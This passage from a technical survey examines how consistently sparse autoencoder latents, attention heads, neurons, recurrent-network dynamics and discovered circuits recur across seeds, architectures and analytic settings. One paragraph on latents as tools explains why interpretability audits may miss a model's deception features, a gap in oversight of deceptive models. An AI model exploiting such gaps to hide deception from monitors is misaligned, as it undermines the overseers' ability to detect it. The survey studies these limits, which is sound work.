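Paulo and Belrose attribute seed dependence to the many local optima of the SAE's loss. More training makes SAEs from different seeds more similar, but only up to a point. In the main setup of Gerasimov and colleagues, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens.

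Changing the activation rule has a larger effect. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several rules on the same layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of k.

| Rule | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
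| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

At similar sparsity, the more stable rules reconstruct the activations less accurately. The ReLU SAE leaves 16.7 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 10.8 per cent for TopK. Gerasimov and colleagues also tried giving more weight in the loss to directions with little variance. This reduced instability but made the reconstruction substantially worse.

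#### Archetypal SAEs

*Archetypal SAE* (2025) proposed requiring every dictionary direction to be a weighted average of fixed reference points, or to lie within a small distance of such an average. The reference points come from clustering the activations. With this method, which was developed for vision models, SAEs from different runs learned similar dictionaries.

Brzozowski and Chung found that this agreement arose because all the runs began with the same cluster centres as their directions, so the distance between their dictionaries was zero before training. The table gives the distances for Pythia-160m, measured as 1 minus the cosine similarity, averaged over matched latents.

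| SAE | Distance between runs | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| TopK, shared start | 0.112 | 0.914 |

An ordinary TopK SAE with the shared start was more consistent than the archetypal one and reconstructed the activations much better. When Brzozowski and Chung gave archetypal SAEs different random starts, the dictionaries converged about half as fast as those of TopK SAEs. They tested only one layer of one language model and one class of images, and did not search for better settings, so the archetypal restriction may help elsewhere.

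A shared initialization can still be a useful convention for teams that want comparable dictionaries, and it reduced accuracy only slightly here. But the resulting agreement is not evidence that the latents reflect the network, because the experiments did not test whether a different shared initialization would produce the same latents.

#### End-to-end training

The usual loss rewards accurate reconstruction whether or not the network uses what the SAE reconstructs. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, inserted the SAE's output into the network and trained the SAE to preserve the network's predictions. Training only to preserve predictions made the latents less consistent across seeds than the usual loss did. Many different dictionaries can produce the same predictions through different computations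 in the later layers.

Adding a term for the reconstruction error in those later layers restored consistency to roughly the level of ordinary SAEs. The combined method also needed fewer active latents per token. In one comparison on GPT-2 Small, it used 37 where an ordinary SAE used 69, and it harmed the predictions slightly less. Its directions were less tightly clustered, which suggests less splitting, but training took 2 to 3.5 times as long. The reason to train end-to-end is therefore to find latents that matter to the network, since the latents are no more consistent across seeds than those of ordinary SAEs.

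#### Pooling and other methods

Gerasimov and colleagues also tried combining SAEs after training. They pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and trained the resulting SAE briefly. It had far fewer unstable latents than an ordinary SAE and almost the same explained variance. It scored slightly higher on two standard benchmarks and slightly lower on two others. The main drawback is having to train several SAEs to obtain one. During the final training, some latents drifted towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction.

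Brzozowski and Chung report in a companion paper that tying each latent's encoder weights to its decoder direction improved both consistency and reconstruction, with no extra settings to tune. If this holds on other models, improving consistency need not reduce reconstruction accuracy.

All these comparisons depend on how researchers measure consistency. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses three measures: the average cosine between each latent and its nearest counterpart, the share of latents for which this cosine exceeds 0.7, and the share that pass a stricter test like Paulo and Belrose's. It also excludes latents whose encoder and decoder directions barely align, most of which collapsed during training.

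Even cosine similarity can be misleading if the activations have a large mean, because directions close to that mean have high cosines with each other. On Pythia-160m, Brzozowski and Chung found an average cosine of 0.36 between different cluster centres, which fell to 0.002 after they subtracted the mean activation.

### Latents as tools

Many researchers accept that latents aren't unique and use them anyway. Paulo and Belrose call an SAE's latents a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space". For some purposes, such as detecting a topic or changing the model's tone, a latent only has to work reliably, which a user can check directly. It doesn't matter that another seed would have produced a different latent. Gerasimov and colleagues' results support this view, because the latents that carry most of the signal tend to reappear.

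*PhysSAE* (2026) makes a similar case for networks that solve physics equations. Latents from SAEs with different seeds matched poorly, with an average cosine of about 0.35, but a measure of how narrowly the network's causal effects were localized stayed stable across seeds of the physics network. This does not directly show that the measure is stable across SAE seeds.

The pragmatic view gives less support to claims about what a model lacks. Some researchers have hoped to list all of a model's features to verify, for example, that it will never lie. But if an auditor finds no latent for deception, another seed or a larger dictionary might still produce one. Unstable latents are active less often on average, so a rare behaviour may be especially easy to miss. Absorption also makes monitoring harder, because a latent for deception could exist and still fail to activate on a kind of deception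 that has its own latent.

Explanations that name individual latents are also at risk, because another SAE may not contain those latents. A claim about the subspace they span is more likely to survive, as in the example of the two dictionaries in a plane. Readable descriptions do not show which latents will reappear. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, automatic descriptions of the latents could still score highly, but few latents reappeared across seeds. Comparing SAEs trained with several seeds can therefore reveal instability that is not apparent from the descriptions.

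A latent can pass this check and still be wrong. Comparing seeds reveals errors that vary from run to run, but absorption results from the training objective. A latent for words beginning with S could reappear under every seed and fail to activate on "short" every time.

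## Retraining with another seed, size or architecture

Explaining a network by its attention heads does not require a sparse autoencoder, so the explanation does not depend on an autoencoder's seed. It may still depend on the network's own seed, because training the same design on the same text with a different seed may produce different heads. A network with another architecture may have no attention heads.

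### Attention heads across seeds

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 1,210 small language models to find out how often the same heads reappear. They trained 24 configurations from 50 seeds each, varying the number of layers (two, four or eight), the number of heads per layer (8 or 16), the optimizer (one of two) and whether the model had MLPs. They also trained GPT-2 Small from five seeds with each optimizer.

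Queries and keys have no fixed coordinates, so the researchers compared what each head attends to. On a prompt of n tokens, a head's attention pattern is an n × n table. Row i gives the share of attention that token i pays to itself and to each earlier token, and every row adds up to 1. The stability score of a head comes from four steps:

1. Treat the head's table as one long vector, and take its cosine similarity with the table of every head in the same layer of a second model.
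2. Average each similarity over 100 prompts.
3. Keep the best match.
4. Repeat for all the other seeds and average the best matches.

A score of 1 means that every other seed has a head in that layer with the same pattern. In an eight-layer model with eight heads per layer, the average score was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. Other deep models had a similar dip. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was between 40 and 80 per cent of the way through the network. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models, although the 12-layer models were also trained on a different, larger dataset.

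The scores depend on prompt length. Suppose one head always attends to the previous token and another always attends to the current one. Their tables agree only in the first row, because the first token can attend only to itself. For a prompt of n tokens, their cosine similarity is therefore 1/n, which is 0.2 for 5 tokens and 0.02 for 50. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as they lengthened the prompts from 5 to 50 tokens. They attribute this to more varied interactions between tokens, but some of the fall would occur for any two heads that differ, because the prompts are longer.

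Comparing layers on the same prompts avoids this problem, but a good match is still easier to find in a layer whose heads all resemble each other, whatever the seed. The researchers measured this resemblance too, and middle-layer heads were the least like the other heads in their layer. The dip in the middle layers may therefore partly reflect this variety, which the stability score does not correct for. The score also ignores what a head copies from the tokens it attends to, so two heads can score 1 and still pass on different information.

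The dip has little to do with heads shifting to a neighbouring layer from one model to another. When the researchers let a head match any head in any layer, scores rose only slightly and the pattern remained. Most of the best matches were still at the same depth, though they were more spread out in the middle layers.

#### What makes heads more stable

Training with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, made heads clearly more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without MLPs, but made little difference in shallow models with MLPs. It hardly changed how well the models predicted text, so a developer could use it to make heads more reproducible.

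Bali and colleagues suspected that growing weights caused the instability. In all 18 configurations with at least four layers, the layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable, with correlations from −0.03 to −0.96. But you can't tell what a head does from the size of its query weights alone, since doubling the queries and halving the keys leaves every attention score unchanged. The optimizer experiment is better evidence because it changes the training itself. It shows that weight decay improves stability, but not that it does so by keeping the query weights small.

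#### Whether the unstable heads matter

In one model per configuration, the researchers also set each head's output to zero and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. They report that the deeper the layer, the more important its unstable heads are relative to its other heads. If so, the heads that most need explaining are the hardest to find again in another model.

The evidence for this is thin. The researchers describe the correlations within layers as "small and somewhat noisy". A layer of eight heads gives only eight data points, so a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.71 to be significant at the 5 per cent level.

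The residual stream was more stable than the heads that write to it. The researchers compared streams using *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which measures how similar a model's activations are for each pair of inputs and then compares those similarities between two models. Rotating one model's activations does not change the CKA score, so this finding is compatible with the earlier one that the residual streams of different seeds look like random rotations of each other. It is hard to say how much more stable the stream is, because CKA scores and cosines between attention tables are on different scales and neither has a baseline for unrelated models.

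### Heads that attend to the previous token

Trott looked only for previous-token heads, which Trott calls 1-back heads. These direct most of their attention from each token to the one just before it. Trott measured the average share of attention that each head gave to the previous token in ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. The tests covered Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using nine seeds for each size and 16 points during training.

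Strong previous-token attention appeared at about the same point in all four model sizes, after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion of the 300 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to the strongest head of every model at every checkpoint explained 95 per cent of the variance. In larger models, these heads developed slightly earlier and more steeply, and the strongest heads reached higher peaks.

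Trott also reports that the growth curves of two seeds of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for models of different sizes. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly. The agreement in when the rise begins is better evidence.

The heads' positions were less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter model, the strongest head formed in layer 3 under some seeds and in layer 4 under others. Across model sizes, the strongest head showed only some tendency to form in the middle layers.

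Trott's result is compatible with the instability of middle-layer heads because the two studies use different criteria. Trott takes the highest score among all heads, so a model passes if it has one suitable head anywhere. Bali and colleagues require every head to have a counterpart, usually in the same layer. Trott also deliberately chose an easy case. Attending to the previous token is simple and obviously useful for predicting text, and Trott argues that if mechanisms generalize at all, they should do so here. Trott didn't test whether the heads have the same effect on each model's predictions.

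### Neurons that recur

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, the best-known earlier study of this kind, correlated every pair of neurons across five seeds of GPT-2 over 100 million tokens. It found that only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons had consistent counterparts. These neurons were usually easy to interpret and fell into a few families. The study also found recurring functional roles, such as switching off an attention head or changing how evenly the model spreads its prediction over possible next words.

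The percentage depends on how a match is defined. For each neuron, the researchers find the highest correlation with any neuron in the other model. They then make random mixtures of the other model's neurons, find the highest correlation with any mixture, and subtract it. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) uses the same measure and calls a neuron universal if the difference exceeds 0.5.

Suppose a neuron has a counterpart with a correlation of 0.9, but the best random mixture reaches 0.5. The difference is only 0.4, so the neuron fails the test despite its close match. Subtracting the random baseline makes sense for testing whether individual neurons are special, because it discounts matches that random directions would also produce. But a low percentage of passing neurons doesn't show that the other model lacks the information carried by the neurons that fail. The other model may divide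 the same subspace among its neurons differently, as Li and colleagues' image classifiers did.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared the neurons of a Transformer with their nearest equivalent in Mamba, a language model without attention, and found almost no similarity. They conclude that neurons are the wrong unit for such comparisons. Mamba has no real counterpart to a Transformer's MLP neurons, so the result limits the measure's use across architectures but doesn't contradict the figure for GPT-2.

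### Features in Transformers and Mamba

Each Mamba layer keeps a fixed-size state that it updates at each token. Before the update, a short convolution mixes each token with the few tokens before it. Unlike a Transformer, which can access any earlier token directly, Mamba can use distant text only through what the state retains.

Wang and colleagues compared the 12-layer Pythia-160M with a 24-layer Mamba model of 130 million parameters. Both were trained on the same dataset with the same tokenizer. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 latents after every layer of each model, then ran the models and autoencoders on a million tokens. For each Pythia latent, they found the Mamba latent whose activations correlated with it most strongly.

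Some latents would fail to match even without a change of architecture, so the researchers ran two further comparisons, one with only the autoencoders retrained and one with a Pythia model that had a different seed.

| What differs | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Autoencoders only | 0.81 |
| Autoencoders and the model's seed | 0.76 |
| Autoencoders and the model's architecture | 0.74 |

Most of the shortfall from a perfect score of 1 comes from retraining the autoencoders, which lowers the score by 0.19. A new model seed lowers it by another 0.05, and a new architecture by only 0.02 more. For over 60 per cent of Pythia's latents, it made almost no difference whether the second model was Mamba or another Pythia.

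The last step may be a little larger than 0.02. Mamba has twice as many layers, so each Pythia latent's best match came from about 590,000 candidates in Mamba but only 295,000 in the other Pythia, and the best match among more candidates tends to score higher.

Many of the best matches are also between simple latents. More than 30 per cent of Pythia's latents had a correlation above 0.95 with some Mamba latent, but when the researchers inspected such pairs, they mostly found latents that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a digit. Both models receive these tokens as input, so matches between such latents reveal little about what the models compute. Latents for more complex patterns typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, and these pairs often shared a theme but differed in which examples activated them most.

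These averages seem to conflict with the overlap of only 42 per cent that Paulo and Belrose found between autoencoders with different seeds. Much of the difference comes from how the studies matched latents. Paulo and Belrose paired them one to one by their weights, while Wang and colleagues compared activations and allowed a match in any layer, even if several latents matched the same one.

Matching latents were at roughly the same relative depth in Pythia and Mamba. For example, a latent in layer 4 of Pythia usually had its counterpart around layer 8 of Mamba. The researchers repeated the comparison with RWKV, another recurrent language model, and found slightly lower correlations but similar results overall.

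### Circuits in Mamba

Two models with matching latents may still process them differently, so Wang and colleagues also looked for an *induction circuit*, which continues a repeated sequence. If "Harry Potter" appears in a text and "Harry" comes up again later, the circuit predicts "Potter".

In a Transformer, a previous-token head copies information about "Harry" to the position of "Potter". At the second "Harry", an *induction head* then attends to the position that carries this information and raises the logit of "Potter".

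To find the equivalent in Mamba, the researchers replaced parts of its computation with values from a run in which the earlier text contained a different name. Replacing the state in layer 17 lowered the logit of the right answer by 8 to 10 points, whether the two occurrences of the first word were 8 or 128 tokens apart. Layer 20, the next most important, accounted for at most about 2 points. Working backwards, they found that the crucial information enters layer 17's state at the token after "Potter", here "smiled". The convolution at that token combines "Harry" and "Potter" and writes both into the state, which the model can then query at the second "Harry".

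Both models therefore associate a word with its successor and look up the association when the word appears again. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models implement the same algorithm. At a finer level of detail the algorithms differ, because Mamba stores the pair one position late and Transformers do not. The researchers call this the *off-by-one* motif. Mamba could write the pair into its state at "Potter" itself, and they do not know why it doesn't. They acknowledge that their comparison of the circuits is qualitative.

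The same delay appears in another task and a larger model. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied a 48-layer Mamba with 370 million parameters in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*. Their prompts are like the one about Mary and John but have three names. In one, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to an office, Lauren and Isaac give away a necklace, and the model has to name the recipient, Lucas. The model got about 96 per cent of such prompts right.

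Layer 39 was a bottleneck. The researchers blocked all layers from moving task-relevant information between positions, then restored layers one at a time until accuracy returned to about 90 per cent. Layer 39 was always the first they needed. Layer 15 was also in every resulting set, while layer 0 was in only 18 per cent of them. Interventions on layer 39's convolution showed that the convolution shifts each name one position forward before the name enters the state.

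Ensign and Garriga-Alonso could also control the model's answer by editing the inputs to layer 39's state. They averaged these inputs for each name, then subtracted one name's average and added another's. This changed the model's preferred answer to the new name more than 95 per cent of the time. Averages from the first, second and third names in a prompt were interchangeable, but those from the fourth and fifth positions, where names appear for the second time, did not work well when used at the first three positions.

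The circuit is incomplete because the researchers don't know what information earlier layers exchange or how later layers turn the output of layer 39 into an answer. It is also hard to compare directly with the GPT-2 circuit for this task, because they found prompts with two names too easy to be informative and used three. The study does show that patching and ablation, developed mainly on Transformers, can locate a mechanism in Mamba. Since two teams found the off-by-one shift in different Mamba models, it may be a property of the architecture, but neither team retrained its model from a new seed to check.

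In more recent experiments on number embeddings by Fu and colleagues, two recurrent models, Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, resembled a Transformer, but an LSTM did not. Bali and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which Michaelov, Levy and Bergen followed six seeds each of Pythia, Mamba and RWKV models through training and reported that they pass through consistent phases of behaviour. The models could behave similarly at each stage and still use different mechanisms.

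### Fixed points in recurrent networks

Neuroscientists have studied the same question in smaller recurrent networks, which they use as models of brain circuits. They often describe such a network by its *fixed points*, the states that stay the same while the input is constant.

Suppose a single unit replaces its value h with tanh(2h) at each step. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The unit has fixed points at 0, 0.96 and −0.96. After a small push away from 0, it moves to 0.96 or −0.96, depending on the direction of the push. After a small push away from either of those, it returns, so it can remember one bit. With tanh(3h) instead, the outer fixed points would be at 0.995 and −0.995, but there would still be two stable states with an unstable one between them.

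In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) asked whether architecture affects this layout. For each of three tasks, they set out to train 2,880 networks, varying the architecture (a plain recurrent network and three with gates that control what the network keeps), the activation function, the number of units, the strength of weight decay and the seed.

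In one task, the network had to remember the latest nonzero value, +1 or −1, on each of three input channels. The trained networks had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of the three values, arranged like the corners of a cube. Unstable fixed points between them directed the network's state to the correct corner when an input changed.

The researchers compared the geometry of these networks using *singular vector canonical correlation analysis* (SVCCA), which looks for linear combinations of units in two networks that rise and fall together. The networks clustered by architecture and activation function on this measure. The researchers also compared layout by drawing a graph of each network's fixed points and recording how often a small push from one led to another. These graphs were nearly the same across all the networks.

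Part of this agreement follows from the task, because any network that has to hold three bits for a long time needs eight separate stable states or something equivalent. The researchers also excluded the fewer than 10 per cent of networks whose number of fixed points differed from the most common one. The similar arrangement of the unstable points is stronger evidence that the networks converged on one solution.

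The second task, producing a sine wave of a requested frequency, gave a similar result. Results on the third task varied more between networks. In this task, the network received two noisy signals and had to keep a running total of whichever one a cue selected. All the architectures stored the total along a line of approximate fixed points, but the layout of that line varied with the activation function. The plain networks updated the total along a single direction, whereas the gated networks used many.

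In a further experiment, on the third task, similarity by the geometric measure, SVCCA, could be higher between an untrained network and a trained one than between two trained networks with different activation functions. The score depended more on the activation function than on whether the network could do the task. Maheswaranathan and colleagues therefore advise caution with both SVCCA and CKA. The same concern applies to the comparison of residual streams across seeds.

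### Tasks with several solutions

Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about the dynamics. For each of three tasks, they trained 400 plain recurrent networks with 20 to 50 units and found that the networks solved the same task in several distinct ways.

In one task, the network receives a "Ready" pulse and then, 20 to 50 steps later, a "Set" pulse. It must then wait for the same interval before producing a "Go" pulse. Some networks followed the same path through their state space during both intervals, with the Set pulse moving them back to an earlier point on it. Others timed the first interval with a roughly circular motion in a separate region. Both kinds performed well on the intervals they had trained on.

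The difference became obvious when Turner and colleagues delayed the Set pulse beyond the trained range. A network that used one path for both intervals reached its end and produced "Go" before "Set" arrived, while a network with the circular motion kept cycling. They reduced each network's dynamics to a small graph, and four graphs covered 93 per cent of the 400 networks.

They then repeated the task with two gated architectures. One solution did not appear in any of the 400 plain networks but was the most common one in the GRU, one of the gated architectures. The solution may still be possible in plain networks, because zero occurrences in 400 independent trials is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.75 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Other solutions appeared in all three architectures.

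The disagreement with the 2019 study may come from the choice of tasks. Turner and colleagues also tested networks on the running-total task and found only quantitative differences among them, consistent with the earlier result. They conjecture that tasks allow several solutions when the output matters only at the end of a trial.

The smallest example shows how this can happen. A network of two neurons starts in the state (1, 0) and is trained to reach (0, 1) at time 10. Training 10,000 such networks produced some that settle near the target, some that circle past it repeatedly, and some that pass through it once and then decay to zero. The loss depends only on the state at time 10, so it does not favor any of these behaviors over the others.

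The time at which the output matters doesn't seem to be the only factor. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026) trained 20 networks of 100 units to switch between four rhythms on command. The loss covered four seconds of every 4.5-second interval, so the output mattered almost all the time. The slowest rhythm used its own population of units in all 20 networks, but the overlap among the units used by the other three rhythms varied from run to run.

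The networks also switched rhythms in three ways. Some switches activated a different set of units, and others shifted the average activity, which moved the network close to a different unstable fixed point. In the rest, the units kept oscillating but changed their timing, so that some frequencies cancelled out in the average. The method a network used for a given pair of rhythms depended on the seed. The loss measured only how much of the output's power fell in the right frequency band, so the shape of the wave could vary. How tightly the task constrains the output may therefore matter as much as when it does.

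### Which claims recur

The table sorts these results by the kind of claim a researcher might hope to carry over to another network.

| Kind of claim | New seed | New size or architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Location: which layer or head | Approximate layer, least reliably in the middle | Relative depth for many features |
| Direction: which coordinates | Not without alignment | No shared coordinates to begin with |
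| Function: what some component does | Holds for simple cases, such as previous-token attention | Holds for induction if described coarsely |
| Dynamics: layout of fixed points | Depends on the task | Depends on the task, and some solutions favour one architecture |
| Timing: when a mechanism appears | Very regular for previous-token attention | Regular across sizes of Pythia |

The claims about function and timing look the most robust, but they are also the easiest to satisfy. For example, "some head in this model attends to the previous token" doesn't specify the head, its layer or its effect. Researchers have also tested such claims mostly on mechanisms they had reason to expect in every model. The table doesn't show that a complicated mechanism would reappear with the same function in a different location.

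Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, order criteria for comparing whole representations by strength. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first also passes the second. Suppose one model places three inputs at 0, 1 and 3 on a line, and another places them at 0, 1 and 9. Each input has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so they pass a criterion that compares nearest neighbours, but they fail the stronger criterion of having the same distances between inputs. Studies that seem to contradict each other about whether models converge may therefore only be using criteria of different strength.

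Some contradictions come from how researchers process the scores. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest similarity. When LLaMA language models were compared with vision models, this maximum rose with model size (a trend of 0.68), but after a standard correction for chance it fell with size (−0.85). Shi, Han and colleagues attribute the reversal to using the maximum, whose chance level rises with the number of dimensions a representation effectively uses. When they instead compared fixed layers, at the middle or the end of the language models, the correction did not reverse the trend.

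The scores for attention heads and autoencoder latents are also maxima. Each is the best match among many candidates, so it rises with the number of candidates and their similarity to one another. Comparing trained models with untrained ones, or using mismatched inputs, would show how much of a score such as 0.70 or 0.74 comes from the search. Even a well-calibrated score applies only to the inputs used to compute it. Turner and colleagues' networks behaved alike throughout their training range, but many of the differences between their solutions appeared only outside it.

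## Choices made in circuit discovery

Researchers who choose different prompts or settings can report different circuits for the same behaviour of the same network. Three studies from 2026 disagree about whether such circuits describe different mechanisms or the same mechanism in different ways.

### From prompts to a circuit

Automated methods treat a transformer as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, and an edge runs from one node to any later node that reads its output from the residual stream. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges if we count each head's query, key and value inputs separately.

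Michael Hanna, Sandro Pezzelle and Yonatan Belinkov introduced edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), one of the most widely used circuit discovery methods, in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024). The analyst has to make a choice at every step of EAP-IG.

| Step | What happens | What the analyst chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the network on prompts that elicit the behaviour and on corrupted versions with a different right answer | Prompts and type of corruption |
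| 2 | Reduce each output to one number | Metric, such as the right answer's logit minus a wrong one's |
| 3 | Estimate how much the metric would change if an edge carried a replacement value | Replacement value and method of estimation |
| 4 | Combine each edge's scores across prompts | Mean or median |
| 5 | Keep the highest-scoring edges that connect to one another | Circuit size or threshold |
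| 6 | Ablate all the other edges and compare the circuit with the full network | Type of ablation and measure of faithfulness |

Step 3 relies on an estimate because patching every edge separately would take at least one run per edge and prompt. Plain edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in an edge's value by the gradient of the metric on the clean prompt. Suppose the value z falls from 2 to 0 and the metric is max(0, z − 1.5). The metric falls by 0.5, but the gradient at z = 2 is 1, so EAP estimates a fall of 2. EAP-IG averages the gradient at several points between the two runs. The gradient is 1 for the first quarter of the way and 0 for the rest, so with enough points the estimate approaches 0.5. A third variant averages the gradient at only the two end points and estimates a fall of 1. In a real network even EAP-IG is approximate, because other edges change too.

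Step 4 can also change the result. If one edge scores 8 on every fourth prompt and 0 on the rest, and another scores 1 on every prompt, the first ranks higher by mean and the second ranks higher by median.

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) gave an early warning about step 6. They found that a circuit's faithfulness scores were highly sensitive to seemingly minor changes in how researchers ablate the rest of the network. They concluded that the scores reflect the researchers' methods as well as the circuit.

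### Resampled prompts and changed settings

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the circuits themselves vary. They first computed edge effects in GPT-2 Small exactly, without gradients. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half the mean. With EAP's estimates, it often exceeded the mean.

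They then ran EAP-IG repeatedly on GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. The tasks were subject–verb agreement, "Greater-Than" (completing a year with a later one) and indirect object identification (IOI), the task with Mary, John and the bottle of milk. In one test they resampled the same prompts with replacement 100 times. In others they generated new datasets or reworded the prompts.

They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two ten-edge circuits that share five edges score 5/15, or 0.33. *Circuit error* is the share of prompts on which a circuit's answer differs from the full model's. The researchers did not reword the agreement prompts, so the last two columns cover only the five combinations of model and task with results for all three tests.

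| What changed | Overlap, all results | Overlap, same five | Circuit error, same five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts resampled | 0.561 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Prompts reworded | 0.799 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Surprisingly, resampling old prompts changed the circuits more than writing new ones. This may be partly because a resample contains only about 63 per cent of the original prompts, with repeats making up the rest. But the resampled circuits were also much worse. On IOI, their error for the base Llama model was 66 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for circuits from new datasets. The two tests may therefore differ in something besides sampling, such as circuit size.

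Circuits found with different settings could share almost no edges. On Greater-Than, two circuits for the instruction-tuned Llama model had 28 and 10 edges and shared only three, although their errors were nearly equal, at 19 and 20 per cent. The settings used different replacement values, and one summed the scores while the other took their median. On IOI, two circuits shared only one edge, but both gave the wrong answer on more than two thirds of prompts, so their differences are weak evidence about how the model does the task.

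All the circuits in this comparison were small, with 3 to 33 edges, so a few borderline edges can lower the index considerably. Replacing two edges in a seven-edge circuit reduces the index to 5/9, or 0.56. The variation was also limited, as only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any of the 330 Greater-Than circuits found for GPT-2 Small under many combinations of settings. The most common edge appeared in 91.5 per cent of these circuits.

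### Different edges with a shared core

Circuits with different edges may still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this on a copying task. The model sees a sequence of random words, some unrelated words and then the start of the sequence again, and has to continue it. They set up five conditions, drawing the words from one of four bands of frequency in the training text or from a mixture of all four. To find the circuits, they used ACDC, an older method that tests edges one at a time and removes those whose ablation barely changes the output. They ran it on five Pythia models, with three sets of words per condition, and obtained 75 circuits.

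In Pythia-1.4b, the largest model, circuits from different frequency bands had an average overlap of 0.366. Circuits found using different words from the same band overlapped by only 0.385, so most of the variation was unrelated to frequency. The gap was small but statistically reliable in all five models.

The circuits' behaviour differed much less than their structure. On average, Pythia-1.4b's circuits got 88 per cent of prompts right on their own band and 86 per cent on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of a circuit's accuracy, and swapping internal states between bands changed the output as predicted at least 94 per cent of the time. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the structural differences are artefacts of extraction, which they call "phantom specialization".

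One of their tests is weaker than it looks. They added each band's "specific" edges to the edges common to all five conditions, and accuracy in Pythia-1.4b rose by 0.756 on that band and by 0.733 on the others. But in all five models, the gain on the original band equals the entire difference in accuracy between the common edges and the full circuit. This suggests that they added all the circuit's remaining edges, including many that other bands share. If so, we would expect accuracy to rise on the other bands too.

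The circuits were not fully interchangeable either. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits found on common words scored 71.7 per cent on rare words, while circuits found on rare words scored 92.1 per cent on common words. The rare-word circuits were larger, which may explain why they transferred better.

To check that their tests could detect distinct mechanisms, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue: copy from the prompt or answer from a memorized table. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that the rules used different components. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211, compared with 0.789 for circuits for the same rule, and the components specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

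### Variants of the same task

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made larger changes to the prompts. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks by changing the syntax, subject matter or complexity (for example, the number of people in an IOI prompt). For each variant, they used EAP-IG to find a circuit with the top 5 per cent of edges in GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen2.5 7B. They then paired variants and tested whether each variant's circuit worked about as well on the other variant as the other variant's own circuit did, allowing for sampling noise.

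| Task | Works both ways | Works one way | Works neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All 136 pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In the entity-binding task, a prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one box. In Qwen, a circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. When a circuit transfers in only one direction, one variant's mechanism may include the other's. The strongest evidence of different mechanisms therefore comes from the seven pairs of variants in which neither circuit transferred to the other.

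A faithful circuit can also combine several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed equal numbers of addition and entity-binding prompts and found one circuit for the mixture in Llama. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. The circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the one for entity binding alone scored 0.12 on addition. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28 per cent belonged to both single-task circuits, 15 per cent only to the addition circuit and 55 per cent only to the entity-binding circuit. The faithfulness score did not reveal that averaging scores across prompts had merged two mechanisms.

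### Seven analytic choices at once

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) studied only IOI in GPT-2 Small, but varied seven choices in combination: the discovery method, the ablation, the corruption, the metric, the size threshold, the prompt template and the random sample of prompts. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold. The median pair of circuits overlapped by 4 per cent.

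Mahale also turned each circuit into a statement of the kind a company might file under the European Union's AI Act, giving the circuit's dominant layers and rough size. The statements for two circuits chosen at random differed 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next most common attributed it to late layers.

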